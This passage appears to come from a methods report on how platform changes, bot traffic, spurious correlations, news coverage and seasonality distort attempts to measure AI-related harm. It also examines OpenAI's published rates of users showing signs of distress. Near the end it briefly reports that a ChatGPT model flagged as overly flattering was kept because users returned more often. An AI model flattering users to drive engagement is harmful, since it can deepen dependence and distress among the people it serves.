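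The engineers looked for group behaviour instead. The bots seemed to follow every link on a page, including links to "diffs", which compare two versions of an article. When many visitors requested diffs of the same article within a short time, the new filter marked their addresses as part of a bot network. In an early test, it removed about 85% of the supposedly human traffic on 25 May, at the height of the surge, and 3–4% on 12 April, before the surge.

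Wikimedia then corrected the previous few months of data. In October it reported that human page views had fallen by roughly 8% from the same months of 2024, according to Pew Research Center. The 9% rise and the 8% fall cover different periods, so the gap between them isn't the size of the correction. But anyone who checked in June whether chatbots were drawing readers away from Wikipedia would have seen page views rising when they were probably falling.

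The 8% fall may be slightly overstated. Wikimedia normally keeps its raw logs for 90 days, so it probably could not have applied the new filter to 2024. If the filter removes 2% of traffic in an ordinary month, about two points of the fall come from comparing filtered data with unfiltered data. The engineers worked on reducing false positives after the early test, so the filter's effect may be smaller than that.

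### Google's missing impressions

Google Search Console shows website owners how often their site appears in search results, counting each appearance as an "impression". Until September 2025, anyone could add "&num=100" to the address of a Google search and get 100 results on one page instead of the usual ten. Companies that track search rankings did this with automated tools. Each of these searches could add an impression for a site in 80th place, although hardly any human searcher would have scrolled that far.

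After the setting stopped working, Tyler Gargula, a search consultant, examined 319 sites and found that 87.7% had lost impressions and 77.6% had lost some of the search terms for which they had appeared, as reported in Search Engine Land's *77% of sites lost keyword visibility after Google removed num=100*. For 100 Australian marketing campaigns, Edge Marketing's *Google &num=100 Removal Impact* gives an average drop of 49.6%. Meanwhile, the sites' average ranking improved by about one place because the data no longer included the low-ranked listings that had pulled it down.

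Google did not announce the change. According to Zeo, it had removed the visible option from its settings in 2018, but the address trick kept working for seven more years. Google later confirmed that it did not officially support the trick, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Console Impressions Drop Impact With Google Blocking Bots* (2025), and Zeo cites Google's Danny Sullivan as saying that the company disabled it on purpose. The industry infers that automated tools caused the extra impressions, and the inference is a good one because it explains both the fall in impressions and the better rankings.

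A charity that used its search impressions to measure demand for help with chatbot dependence might have seen the count halve within days. The count may since have shifted again because, according to MeasureMinds' *Google Search Console September 2025*, many of the tools have adapted to the change.

### An experiment on a changing feed

Platform changes can affect even a randomised experiment. During the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues switched a random group of Facebook users to a reverse chronological feed and left a control group on Facebook's usual algorithm (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, 2023). The share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% smaller in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. Some readers concluded that the algorithm protected people from misinformation.

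But Meta, which owns Facebook, was changing the algorithm at the time. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes, meant to make untrustworthy news less visible around the election. The published experiment did not report these changes. Using a separate Meta dataset, Bagchi and colleagues estimate that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% after the election. They argue that the emergency changes could explain a considerable part of the 40.9%.

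Random assignment still made the two groups comparable, but the control group was seeing an emergency version of the feed, so the result may not apply to Facebook in normal times. The algorithmic feed's share of untrustworthy content was 59.1% of the chronological feed's. By a rough calculation, if the emergency changes had lowered the algorithmic feed's share by 24% throughout, then without them it would have been about 78% of the chronological feed's (59.1 ÷ 0.76), a difference of 22% instead of 40.9%. The changes could have affected only the last seven or so of the experiment's thirteen weeks, which would make the correction smaller. So the algorithm may well have reduced untrustworthy content in normal times too, but by less than it did in the experiment.

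Bagchi and colleagues acknowledge several of this estimate's weaknesses. They measured untrustworthiness by outlet, whereas the experiment based it on users whom Facebook had reported at least twice for misinformation. Their dates don't exactly match the experiment's, and a surge of election falsehoods could have masked part of the algorithm's effect. Guess and colleagues had acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might have produced different results. One of Guess's co-authors, David Lazer, had blamed "algorithm dynamics" for some of Google's flu errors, so even researchers who know about this problem can run into it.

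### AI changes the instruments

Monitors of AI have a difficulty that flu researchers did not. Flu never ran searches or wrote posts, but AI systems now do both.

Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, reported in June 2026 that bots were making 57.6% of requests, according to IBM's *The web's top user?*. Cloudflare's chief executive had not expected bots to overtake people until 2027. Thales (2026), a security company, puts automated traffic at 53% for 2025. Digital Applied (2026) explains that the two figures are not comparable because Cloudflare's covers only requests for web pages, while Thales's includes other traffic. Neither is an estimate of how many posts or searches come from machines, since a crawler can request a million pages without posting anything on a forum.

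Agents, which click links and fill in forms for users, are a greater worry for monitoring because they behave more like people. Their traffic grew by 7,851% in a year, or about 80-fold, from almost nothing, according to figures from the security firm HUMAN in Fortune (2026). *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web*, which describes the same firm's data, reports that agents made up 1.7% of AI-driven traffic in 2025 and that crawlers and scrapers made up most of the rest.

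In the same data, automated traffic grew by more than 23% and human traffic by about 3%. This difference distorts any rate that is divided by total visits, even if bots never post. If half the traffic was human to begin with, total traffic grew by 13%. A harm that grew at the same rate as human visits would then appear to fall by 9% per visit.

AI search tools also turn one question into many searches. Assertive Media, a marketing agency, cites research that found an average of 9 to 11 searches per question. The agency suspects that some of these reach Google Trends, where "seo" (search engine optimisation) rose sharply to a record high in 2025 and 2026 after two decades of slow movement. Google says it filters out searches by its own AI products. A single term is weak evidence that the filter fails, especially one that the marketing industry's own tools search for constantly. It is less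 clear how well Google can recognise another company's agent when the agent uses an ordinary browser. Google says it removes the vast majority of irregular activity from Trends but in rare cases deliberately leaves some in, so that whoever is responsible doesn't learn that Google has noticed.

Meanwhile, some human traces are disappearing because people now ask chatbots things they would once have typed into a search engine. This lowers $r$ for searches, probably most among the people it is most important for a dependence monitor to detect. Someone who takes every worry to a chatbot may well ask it, rather than a search engine, whether they rely on it too much, so growing dependence could reduce the number of searches about dependence.

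### Sending the same queries twice

Researchers can separate changes in a platform from changes in its users by keeping the users' input the same. Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) did this in *The Rise of AI Search* to measure how often Google answers a search with an AI Overview. They ran about 12,000 real queries from older collections (11,372, according to their supplement) in late 2024 in the seven countries that then had AI Overviews, and ran the same queries again in 2025. In the United States, the share that returned an AI answer rose from 42% to 67%.

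The queries had to be the same because the wording of a search affects whether it gets an AI answer. In those seven countries in 2025, questions got an AI answer 74% of the time, and searches for a particular website only 15%. If people's searches were split evenly between these two kinds, they would see AI answers about 45% of the time. If they then switched to three-quarters questions, the figure would rise to 59%, even if Google changed nothing. Using identical queries rules this out, so Aral and colleagues can attribute the increase to Google's policies or technology.

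The design does not measure how often people see AI answers. Two-thirds of the queries were questions, the kind most likely to get an AI answer, and the researchers ran the queries through a commercial service that simulates searches from each country. A fixed list of queries also becomes less typical as people's search habits change.

Two snapshots also can't show exactly when a change happened. Aral and colleagues ran their first two rounds of searches about ten months apart, and the share of Covid queries with AI answers rose from 1% to 66% in that time. They link the rise to an executive order that President Trump signed in January 2025, and write that it happened "almost overnight". The rise is too large to be a sampling accident, even with only 74 Covid queries, but Google could have made the change at any point in those months, for any number of reasons. Monthly rounds would have narrowed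 down the date.

Analysts can use the same design on their own tools by running a fixed batch of old posts every month through the software that flags signs of dependence. If the number of flags changes, the software has changed. This check would not detect new slang, or people becoming more open about their problems, because the posts stay the same.

### Change logs, overlaps and break tests

A change log is a dated list of everything that could have altered a series. Movement Insights, Wikimedia's data team, keeps a simple one beside its table of average monthly page views. In its notes, the team explains that the 2016 figure dates from before Wikimedia separated automated from human traffic, that the 2022 figure includes an adjustment for several months of lost data, and that it delayed the 2025 figure because a correction was coming.

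Outsiders can log only the platform changes they find out about. Google never announced the end of its 100-result setting, and the public still does not know the exact timing and effect of most of Meta's 63 changes. Bagchi and colleagues note that scientists now register experiments in advance, while platforms do not register changes to their algorithms at all. Outsiders can partly make up for this by saving dated copies of a platform's help pages.

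Too many entries are also a problem. Google made over 250 product launches within AI Overviews and AI Mode in the last quarter of 2025, according to Gadget Hacks, or nearly three a day. Almost any jump in search data will fall close to some launch, so matching dates are poor evidence that the launch caused the jump.

When analysts know that a method is about to change, they can run the old and new versions side by side for a while. If the old version finds 1,000 posts in a month and the new one finds 800, they can multiply later figures by 1.25 to continue the old series. This assumes that the ratio between the two stays the same. Wikimedia's new filter removed a few per cent of traffic on a quiet day and 85% at the peak of the surge, so no single multiplier could have joined its old and new series.

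Recalculating past figures with the new method is better, but it requires the raw data. Wikimedia had to extend its 90-day limit on keeping logs to give its engineers time to recalculate. Outsiders who have saved only monthly totals cannot do so. When records are sensitive, the need to keep raw data conflicts with privacy, since deleting the records protects the people they describe.

If nobody recorded a change, statistics may still reveal it. A test for a structural break asks whether one pattern fits the whole series or whether it fits better with a jump at some date. A simple version is

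$$\ln C_t = a + b\,t + c\,D_t + e_t$$

where $C_t$ is the count in week $t$, $a$ is the starting level, $b$ is the ordinary trend, $D_t$ is 0 before the suspected date and 1 from then on, and $e_t$ is the error. The coefficient $c$ measures the jump. If the 2.4-fold rise from 250 posts to 600 had happened all at once, $c$ would be about 0.88, the natural logarithm of 2.4. The analyst then checks whether $c$ is larger than chance would explain.

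Testing for a break in the data is easy to get wrong. Counts in neighbouring weeks tend to be similar, so a standard test, which assumes they are independent, finds too many breaks. An analyst who doesn't know the date of the break has to test many dates, and one may look significant by chance, so the threshold must be higher. Gradual drift may produce no break. If software catches 2% fewer of the relevant posts each month than the month before, after a year it misses over a fifth of those it used to catch, and the test may treat the loss as part of the trend.

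Even a real break doesn't show which factor in the count changed, but a comparison series can narrow it down. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (Talaga, Wertz and colleagues, 2025) compared reactions to posts from 40 news organisations with reactions to posts from 21 non-news pages. If people were just leaving Facebook, both groups should lose reactions. A fall in reactions to news alone suggests that Facebook was showing less news or that users had lost interest in it.

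Correcting every break is risky too, because some harms start suddenly. A company might release a more flattering chatbot and redesign its app on the same day. Posts about dependence then jump, and the test finds the right date. But if the chatbot caused the jump and an analyst attributes it to the redesign, adjusting the series will remove the harm from the data.

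## How do unrelated trends come to look like an effect of AI?

An analyst can correct for every platform change and still blame AI for something it did not cause. AI use has grown almost continuously since late 2022, so it correlates with nearly anything else that has risen or fallen over the same period. For example, American interest rates rose in 2022 and 2023, which makes it harder to tell how many job losses are due to AI. False matches can also come from testing too many candidates, from news coverage and from the school calendar.

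### Two rising lines

The statistician Udny Yule described the problem in *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?* (1926). He compared the death rate from 1866 to 1911 with the share of marriages that took place in the Church of England. Both fell, and the correlation between them was 0.95. By the usual test, the odds against getting this by chance were many millions to one.

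Yule thought the match was a fluke and that the usual test badly underestimated how common such flukes are. The test assumes that each year's figure is independent of the one before, but death rates and marriage customs change slowly, so 46 years of figures contain far fewer than 46 independent observations. Others explained such results by saying that time influenced both series, but Yule found this unsatisfying because the passage of time does not by itself lower a death rate.

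Yule checked this by drawing cards, and later numbered counters, to make pairs of unrelated series with ten values each. When every value was a fresh draw, the correlations clustered around zero with a standard deviation of 0.32. When each value was a running total of the draws, the standard deviation rose to 0.51. He also made series in which a rise tended to follow a rise, as it does in the growth of AI use. More than a third of the correlations between these were above 0.9 or below -0.9.

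In *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, Granger and Newbold (1974) simulated 100 pairs of unrelated random walks, which are series where each value equals the last one plus a random step. Each series had 50 values. A test that should find a nonexistent relationship 5% of the time found one about three-quarters of the time. When they used five unrelated random walks to explain a sixth, the figure was 96%.

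The standard remedy is differencing, which means comparing the changes from one month to the next instead of the levels. Here is an invented example:

| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot users (millions) | 10 | 12 | 16 | 18 | 22 | 24 | 28 | 30 | 34 |
| Bicycle thefts | 50 | 51 | 52 | 55 | 58 | 59 | 60 | 63 | 66 |

The correlation between the two rows is 0.99, but the correlation between their monthly changes is exactly zero. The number of users grew by 2 million in some months and 4 million in others, and thefts rose by an average of 2 in both kinds of month.

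In Granger and Newbold's experiment with single pairs, differencing cut the false alarms to 8%. They also cite a regression that explained British consumption between 1947 and 1962 from the money supply and one type of spending. Its adjusted R² was 0.99 in levels and −0.03 in changes. (The adjustment for the number of variables can push the figure slightly below zero.)

Using a different measure of correlation doesn't solve the problem. *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks* (2026) shows that it also affects distance correlation, which can detect curved relationships. *Nonsense rank correlations between independent random walks* (2026) examines it for rank correlation.

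Granger and Newbold point out that differencing has limits. When they tested changes in series that were random walks plus some extra noise, they still got about twice as many false alarms as they should have. Differencing also can't remove a confounder that moves both series in the same month, such as a burst of news. It can also hide a real harm. If dependence on a chatbot takes a year to develop, a jump in users this month won't come with a jump in harm this month. Granger and Newbold suggest fitting a model both ways and interpreting the results together. A correlation that appears only in levels is weak evidence of harm, but its absence from the changes doesn't show that AI is harmless.

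### The best match out of ten thousand

Suppose an analyst has 36 monthly figures for some harm and compares them with 10,000 search terms that have nothing to do with it. How strong will the best correlation be? The easiest case is one in which every series is pure noise, with no trend or season. The analyst can convert each correlation $r$ into

$$z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

which roughly follows a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n-3}$, where $n$ is the number of months. For 36 months this is 0.174. On a bell curve, about one value in 10,000 lies more than 3.89 standard deviations from the centre, so the most extreme of 10,000 terms will typically have a $z$ of about 3.89 × 0.174, or 0.68. Converting back gives a correlation of 0.59. The bell curve is an approximation, and the exact distribution puts the figure at 0.60.

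Chance alone would produce a correlation of 0.6 for the best of 10,000 terms, though the same correlation would be impressive if the analyst had tested only one. With 50 million candidates, the number Google's flu team had, the best correlation from chance would be nearly 0.8.

Models that combine several terms make this worse. *Challenges of Big Data Analysis* (2013) describes simulations with 60 observations and up to 6,400 variables, all unrelated to the target. The best combination of four of them was practically indistinguishable from the target.

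Real series are not pure noise, and slow-moving ones match by chance much more easily. Granger and Newbold quote a formula for the variance of the correlation between two unrelated series. If each month's value has a correlation of $\phi$ with the month before in both series, it becomes

$$\operatorname{var}(r) \approx \frac{1}{n} \cdot \frac{1+\phi^2}{1-\phi^2}$$

With $\phi$ at 0.8, the second fraction is about 4.6, so 36 months of data contain about as much information as eight independent months. The best match among 10,000 unrelated terms would then have a correlation of roughly 0.95 with the harm. Seasonal patterns add more matches. If a tenth of the terms have a yearly peak, about 80 of them will peak in the same month as the harm.

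Research on suicide shows how much of a published correlation can disappear once researchers account for the patterns within each series. Earlier American studies had reported correlations of 0.31 to 0.70 between suicide rates and certain Google searches. Tran, Andel and colleagues (2017), in *Low validity of Google Trends for behavioral forecasting of national suicide rates*, examined 29 search series from the United States, Germany, Austria and Switzerland. They used a method called prewhitening, in which they fitted a model to each search series that predicted a month's searches from earlier months, including any yearly pattern. They then applied the same model to the suicide figures and correlated what it left unexplained in the two series. The median correlation, ignoring signs, was 0.09.

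Tran and colleagues tested 1,043 correlations and found 87 statistically significant, where chance would produce about 52. They call that a rough match. It is two-thirds more than expected, but many of the tests used the same deaths, grouped by age or sex, so false positives would tend to cluster. The pattern of results is better evidence that they were flukes. The two largest correlations were for the same search phrase and the same group, older American women, yet more searches went with more suicides three months later (0.56) and fewer two months later (−0.51).

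An analyst can expose a chance match by fixing the list of search terms and testing it on data not used to choose them. *Cross-Correlation Analysis of Monthly Google Search Volume and Suicide in Taiwan, 2012–2022* (Yen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) did this with 37 terms from an earlier study of Taipei, which had linked 18 of them to suicide between 2004 and 2009. The new study used later data for the whole of Taiwan, and prewhitened it. Only "pain" and "Taiwan economy" predicted suicides in the general population, while searches for "suicide" did not. Of these two terms, only "Taiwan economy" had also predicted suicides in the earlier study. The two studies differed in place, period and method, so chance may not explain every failure to replicate.

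Even results that pass a stricter significance threshold can be doubtful. Yen and colleagues set theirs to allow for 37 search terms, but they also tried three time lags and six population groups, which makes 666 tests. At their threshold, chance would produce about one significant result. They found five, two of them for "pain" in overlapping groups. They have an explanation for each, but as Yule remarked, with a little ingenuity one can rationalise almost anything. Among people over 65, for example, searches for "hypnotic" went with fewer suicides, perhaps because the searchers were getting help with insomnia, but insomnia would also have explained a link with more suicides.

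When no new data are available, an analyst can compare the best-matching term with the best matches that arise by chance, which is the approach of *Are Discoveries Spurious?* (2015). One way is to simulate thousands of unrelated series that are as slow-moving and seasonal as the real ones, repeat the whole search for a match on them many times, and count how often the best match is at least as good as the original.

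Testing predictions on unseen data does not expose every false match. A search term that rises in the same season as the harm will probably do so again next year, and two series that are both rising may keep rising. Google's flu model passed this kind of test but later missed a pandemic.

### Searching because of the news

In early 2020, searches about loss of smell looked like a good way to track COVID-19, because few other illnesses cause that symptom so suddenly. *Predicting COVID-19 Incidence Using Anosmia and Other COVID-19 Symptomatology* reports a correlation of 0.56 between these searches and new cases in the United States, and cites another study that found 0.64 for 1 January to 25 March.

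But on 16 March a German newspaper published an interview with a virologist who described the symptom, and media around the world repeated it. Sousa-Pinto, Anto and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of the Impact of Media Coverage on COVID-19–Related Google Trends Data*, looked at 17 countries. In 15 of them, searches for smell loss began to rise that week or the week after, whatever the stage of the local epidemic. For eight countries, the researchers also calculated the correlation between daily searches about smell or taste loss and daily new cases, using only the days before the interview:

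| Country | Cases per million people by 15 March | Correlation before the news |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 411 | 0.80 |
| Spain | 170 | 0.57 |
| France | 81 | 0.55 |
| Germany | 58 | −0.01 |
| Portugal | 24 | −0.31 |
| United Kingdom | 21 | 0.74 |
| United States | 11 | −0.08 |
| Brazil | 1 | −0.01 |

In the United States, there was no correlation before the news. The 0.64 correlation therefore seems to come mostly from the ten days after the interview, when cases and coverage both rose sharply. But there were so few American cases before then that searches could hardly have tracked them, so the table doesn't show that Americans with symptoms weren't searching.

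The Italian figure compares two lines that were both rising, so it can't show on its own that patients were searching. *Tracking COVID-19 using taste and smell loss Google searches* (Asseo, Fierro and colleagues, 2020) avoided that problem by comparing regions within a single week. Across Italian regions, the correlation between searches for smell loss and new cases was 0.97 in the week of 11–17 March, almost all of which came before the news coverage. This suggests that people were searching because they had lost their sense of smell, but in the other weeks the paper examined, the correlation was weak or too uncertain to be useful. The searches also did not track America's second wave that summer. Over the whole period, the correlation between searches for smell loss and the number of news articles about it was 0.50 in the United States and 0.17 in Italy.

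Asseo and colleagues also used a negative control, an outcome that the supposed cause should not affect. They looked at searches for loss of sight and hearing, which were not known symptoms of COVID-19. In the United States, these searches had consistently low correlations with cases. Italy had too few of them to analyse. The US result counts against the idea that people in badly affected states were searching more about their health in general. The control can't test for the effect of the news, because the articles were about smell and taste.

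News coverage could distort a monitor of AI harm in the same way. A widely read story about a user who lost touch with reality will lead people to search for "AI psychosis" whether or not more users are falling ill. The most direct check is to end the data series the day before the coverage began, as Sousa-Pinto and colleagues did, but for a new harm there may be very little earlier data. Comparing countries works only if the story reaches them at different times, and the story about loss of smell reached most of them within two weeks.

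An analyst could instead add a count of news articles to the model. But journalists write more about a harm when there is more of it, so removing everything that rises and falls with coverage may also remove some of the real harm from the estimate.

### School holidays

ChatGPT's traffic fell in the summer of 2023, and people disagreed about whether the boom had ended or students were just on summer break. The AI researcher François Chollet told Fortune (2023) that a seasonal dip was a sign of maturity, because in a real boom new users arrive fast enough to mask seasonal changes. When American schools reopened, US traffic rose by about 12% in a week but stayed well below its spring peak, according to SimilarWeb figures in IBJ.

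Three years later the seasonal pattern is clear. OpenAI's *Learning never stops* (2026) reports that Americans send more than 460 million messages about schoolwork a week at the peak of the school year and more than 180 million in summer, a fall of about 60%. Messages about schoolwork also increase on Sunday evenings.

Sherwood News (2025) reported a less reliable figure, that ChatGPT use had more than halved between May and June, based on data from OpenRouter. But OpenRouter gives software developers access to hundreds of models from many companies (Aubakirova and Midha, 2025, *State of AI*), so a fall in a model's traffic there could mean that developers had switched to another one. The figure may have spread because the holiday explanation was plausible, but the data did not measure pupils' use of ChatGPT.

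Seasonal changes in how people use a chatbot can distort a rate of harm even when the harm is not seasonal. Suppose a chatbot receives a billion messages unrelated to schoolwork every week of the year, and 100,000 of them express distress. In term time it also receives 460 million schoolwork messages a week, so the rate is 68 distressed messages per million. In summer it receives only 180 million schoolwork messages a week, and the rate is 85 per million. If the company released a new model in June, a simple before-and-after comparison would show the rate of distressed messages rising by 24%, although their number had not changed.

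Comparing each month with the same month a year earlier removes regular seasonal changes. But it doesn't separate them from the trend very well when a product is only four years old and has grown enormously each year. School terms also start on different dates in different places, which makes the seasonal pattern less clear in national averages.

A placebo test with false dates is another check. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, just before Christmas and the darkest part of the northern winter. Suppose posts about loneliness were 15% more common in the three months after that date than in the three months before. The analyst repeats the calculation as though the launch had been on 30 November 2018, then 2019, then 2021. If the rise is about 15% every time, winter explains it. Dates in other months show how large a change is normal. If 8 out of 40 false dates give a rise of 15% or more,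 the rise after the real date is unremarkable. But the test can't rule out that some other event in late 2022 caused the rise.

### People and outcomes that AI could not affect

To separate the effects of AI from those of other events that happen as it spreads, an analyst needs a comparison group that went through the same events with less AI. Almost everyone could use ChatGPT from the same day, so there is no natural group without access. In *The Impact of LLM Adoption on Online User Behavior*, Padilla, Lam and colleagues (2025) instead compared people who took it up at different times. They followed 2,041 American households that began using chatbots between December 2022 and December 2023, and compared those that had already started with those that had not. From about 20 weeks after adoption, the adopters' use of ordinary search engines was more than 20% lower.

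If adopters had been spending less time at their computers, their visits to email, shopping and news sites should have fallen too, but those visits did not change. They work as negative controls because chatbots at the time could not replace these sites (most had no access to current news). The controls make a general drop in browsing unlikely, but they would not reveal a change in someone's life that affected only searching and chatbot use. For example, a student who finishes a research project and starts writing it up might search less and try a chatbot while checking email as often as before. People choose when to start using AI, and comparing early with late adopters does not control for their reasons.

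*Little Impact of ChatGPT Availability on High School Student Test Score Performance* (2026) uses the summer dip in ChatGPT activity to estimate how much pupils used it for schoolwork. Where activity falls steeply in the holidays, pupils were probably using it a lot for schoolwork. The study compares test scores in those parts of the United States with scores in places where activity fell less. Comparing places within the same year accounts for the national recovery from pandemic school closures, which happened as ChatGPT spread.

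Places with heavy ChatGPT use might also have recovered from the closures faster or slower than others. To check for this, the study includes a placebo group of children in grades 3 to 8 in the same areas. Most of them, especially those in grades 3 to 5, were too young to be using ChatGPT for schoolwork. If their scores also seem to depend on the area's ChatGPT use, something other than ChatGPT is responsible, unless the apparent effect comes from older children in the group who were using it. If their scores don't seem to depend on it, different rates of recovery are a less likely explanation but still a possible one, since teenagers may have recovered differently from eight-year-olds.

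The study found no meaningful effect on high school scores. Most of its estimates were close to zero and fairly precise, so a large average effect up to 2024 is unlikely. But the data are averages for states and metropolitan areas, so if some pupils learned more with ChatGPT while others used it to avoid learning, the two effects could have cancelled out.

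## Can chat logs show how many users are at risk?

AI companies don't have to wait for users to post on a forum or search for help, because they can look for signs of distress in the conversations themselves. OpenAI did this for ChatGPT and published its first estimates in October 2025, in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025):

| Sign | Share of users in a week | Share of messages |
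|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicide | 0.15% (explicit signs of possible planning or intent) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent) |
| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% was about 1.2 million people and 0.07% about 560,000. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* reported that millions of people a week were sending messages that suggested emotional dependence or plans for self-harm. Each of these two groups had about 1.2 million people, so the total would be 2.4 million if nobody belonged to both. But OpenAI notes that some users show more than one kind of sign, and the total would be 1.2 million if the groups overlapped completely.

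A weekly rate also can't show how many people are affected over a year. If the same 1.2 million people showed signs of suicidal planning every week, the yearly total would be 1.2 million. If they were different people each week, it would be about 62 million. OpenAI could narrow this range by following accounts over time.

The shares of messages are lower than the shares of users because people in distress also talk to ChatGPT about other things. For psychosis or mania, dividing the share of messages (0.01%) by the share of users (0.07%) gives one-seventh, so a user with these signs sent about one-seventh as many flagged messages as the average user sent messages of any kind. If the average user sent 28 messages a week, that would be four flagged messages, or two to six given how heavily OpenAI rounded the 0.01%. The same calculation doesn't work for suicide, because OpenAI used a broader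 definition for messages than for users.

OpenAI warns that these conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the numbers a lot. It expects the estimates to change as its definitions, methods and users change, and says later measurements may not be comparable with earlier ones. If OpenAI published a higher rate next year, such as 0.2%, readers couldn't assume the problem had grown.

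The same announcement reports that clinicians agreed with each other 71–77% of the time about whether ChatGPT's replies were desirable. This figure doesn't measure how well they could tell which users were at risk, so it doesn't show how accurate the estimates are. Two people who decided by tossing coins would agree half the time, so the clinicians' agreement was roughly halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

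Later company figures don't update the estimates. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), published in May, reports that safe responses improved by 50% in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm. The share of safe responses could have risen from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%, and the figure describes the model's behaviour in difficult tests, not how many users are in danger. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) reports that the company gave that figure as an average in October 2026 and said that fewer than 2% of teenage users talk to ChatGPT for more than three hours without a break. These figures measure use, and the average could still include a small group who use it for most of the evening. OpenAI's *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI*, from the same month, reports that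 ChatGPT has 1.2 billion users. If 0.15% of them still showed signs of suicidal planning each week, that would be 1.8 million people, but OpenAI has given no reason to think that the rate stayed the same.

### False alarms when cases are rare

In a footnote, OpenAI describes a trade-off between precision (the share of flagged cases that are real) and recall (the share of real cases that the system flags). To catch a useful share of the real cases, it has to accept some false alarms. The announcement doesn't give a figure for either, but hypothetical figures show why the trade-off is so severe.

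Suppose that 0.15% of users are truly at risk, which is 1,500 in every million, and that the system has a recall of 90%, so it flags 1,350 of them. The number of false alarms depends on its specificity, the share of people without the condition whom it correctly leaves unflagged:

| Specificity | Real cases flagged | False alarms | Precision | Share of all users flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 1,350 | 999 | 57% | 0.23% |
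| 99.8% | 1,350 | 1,997 | 40% | 0.33% |
| 99% | 1,350 | 9,985 | 12% | 1.13% |

A system that is right about 99% of healthy users is wrong about seven out of eight of the people it flags, because there are so many more healthy users for it to be wrong about. In symbols, with $\pi$ for the true rate, $R$ for recall and $S$ for specificity,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)(1-S)}$$

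Signs of psychosis or mania are about half as common as signs of suicidal planning, so false alarms are a bigger problem when detecting them. With a true rate of 0.07%, recall of 90% and specificity of 99.9%, precision is only 39%.

A specificity of 99.9% is also harder to reach than it may seem. Suppose a system checks messages one at a time, flags a user after a single suspicious one, and wrongly flags one harmless message in 10,000. Someone who sends 50 harmless messages in a week then has about a 0.5% chance of being flagged, so specificity among such users is 99.5%. Heavy users are more likely to be flagged by mistake, and the measured rate will rise if people start sending more messages.

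An analyst who wants only the rate, and doesn't need to know which users are at risk, can correct for these errors. The standard method is the Rogan–Gladen correction:

$$\hat{\pi} = \frac{p + S - 1}{R + S - 1}$$

Here $p$ is the share of users the system flagged and $\hat{\pi}$ is the corrected estimate of the true rate. The numerator subtracts $1 - S$, the expected share of false alarms if everyone were healthy. Dividing by the denominator scales up what is left to allow for cases the system missed.

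The correction works well if the analyst knows the specificity almost exactly. Suppose it is really 99.8%. The system flags 0.335% of users, and the formula gives the right answer:

$$\frac{0.00335 - 0.002}{0.9 + 0.998 - 1} \approx 0.0015$$

But if the analyst believes the specificity is 99.9% when it is really 99.8%, the formula subtracts only half of the false alarms, and the estimate comes out at 0.26% instead of 0.15%. That error of a tenth of a percentage point raises the estimated number of people at risk by almost three-quarters. An error in recall matters much less. If the analyst had the right specificity but took recall to be 90% when it was really 80%, the estimate would be 0.13%.

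Telling a specificity of 99.8% from one of 99.9% requires checking a large number of healthy users. Among 1,000 of them, the expected number of false alarms is two at 99.8% and one at 99.9%, which is too small a difference to tell the rates apart. Among 10,000, the expected numbers are 20 and 10, and chance could still make one rate look like the other. The checkers also need a way to decide which users are healthy, and a transcript may not be enough for that.

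OpenAI's announcement doesn't make clear whether its rates are corrected estimates or the shares of users that its system flagged. The two could differ greatly, because a system with a specificity of 99.85% would flag 0.15% of users even if none of them were at risk. False alarms are very unlikely to explain all of OpenAI's 0.15% figure, since some of its users certainly are suicidal, but outsiders can't tell how much of it is false alarms or how many at-risk users the system missed.

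### Distress that ChatGPT did not cause

Even a perfect count of users at risk would not show how many people ChatGPT has harmed. OpenAI points out that symptoms of mental illness and emotional distress exist in every society, so any product with enough users will have some who show them.

Suppose that 1% of adults go through a period of suicidal planning each year, lasting eight weeks on average. In any given week, about 0.15% of adults would be in such a period. If ChatGPT's users were typical and all of them told it about their plans, OpenAI would find a rate of 0.15% even if the product had no effect on anyone. If only a third told it, OpenAI should find 0.05%, and a rate of 0.15% would be alarming. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of suicidal people confide in a chatbot.

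A survey could ask chatbot users and non-users the same questions, but the comparison would help only a little because loneliness would again be a confounder.

A company could learn more by randomly assigning users to different versions of its model and comparing the rates of distress. Suppose 10 million people use each version, and 15,000 users of the first are at risk compared with 16,500 users of the second, a 10% increase. A classifier with 90% recall and 99.9% specificity would flag about 23,500 users of the first version and 24,800 of the second. This increase is only 6%, because the number of false alarms stays nearly the same, but it is still far larger than chance would explain. However, a warmer model may get more people to talk about distress they already had. To rule this out, the company would have to measure users' health outside the chat, for example by surveying a random sample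 of both groups.

Companies already run experiments like this for commercial reasons. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* quotes the New York Times as reporting that the OpenAI team responsible for ChatGPT's tone raised concerns about a model in spring 2025, but managers overruled the team after such tests showed that users kept coming back. The same tests might have shown whether users became more distressed, but OpenAI wasn't looking for that. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that the company's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for self-harm or psychological distress.

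To find out whether people would be better off without a chatbot, researchers have to assign access or amount of use at random, as they have in trials of chatbot use and loneliness. Comparing two versions of a chatbot can't show this.

### Rating 1.5 million Claude conversations

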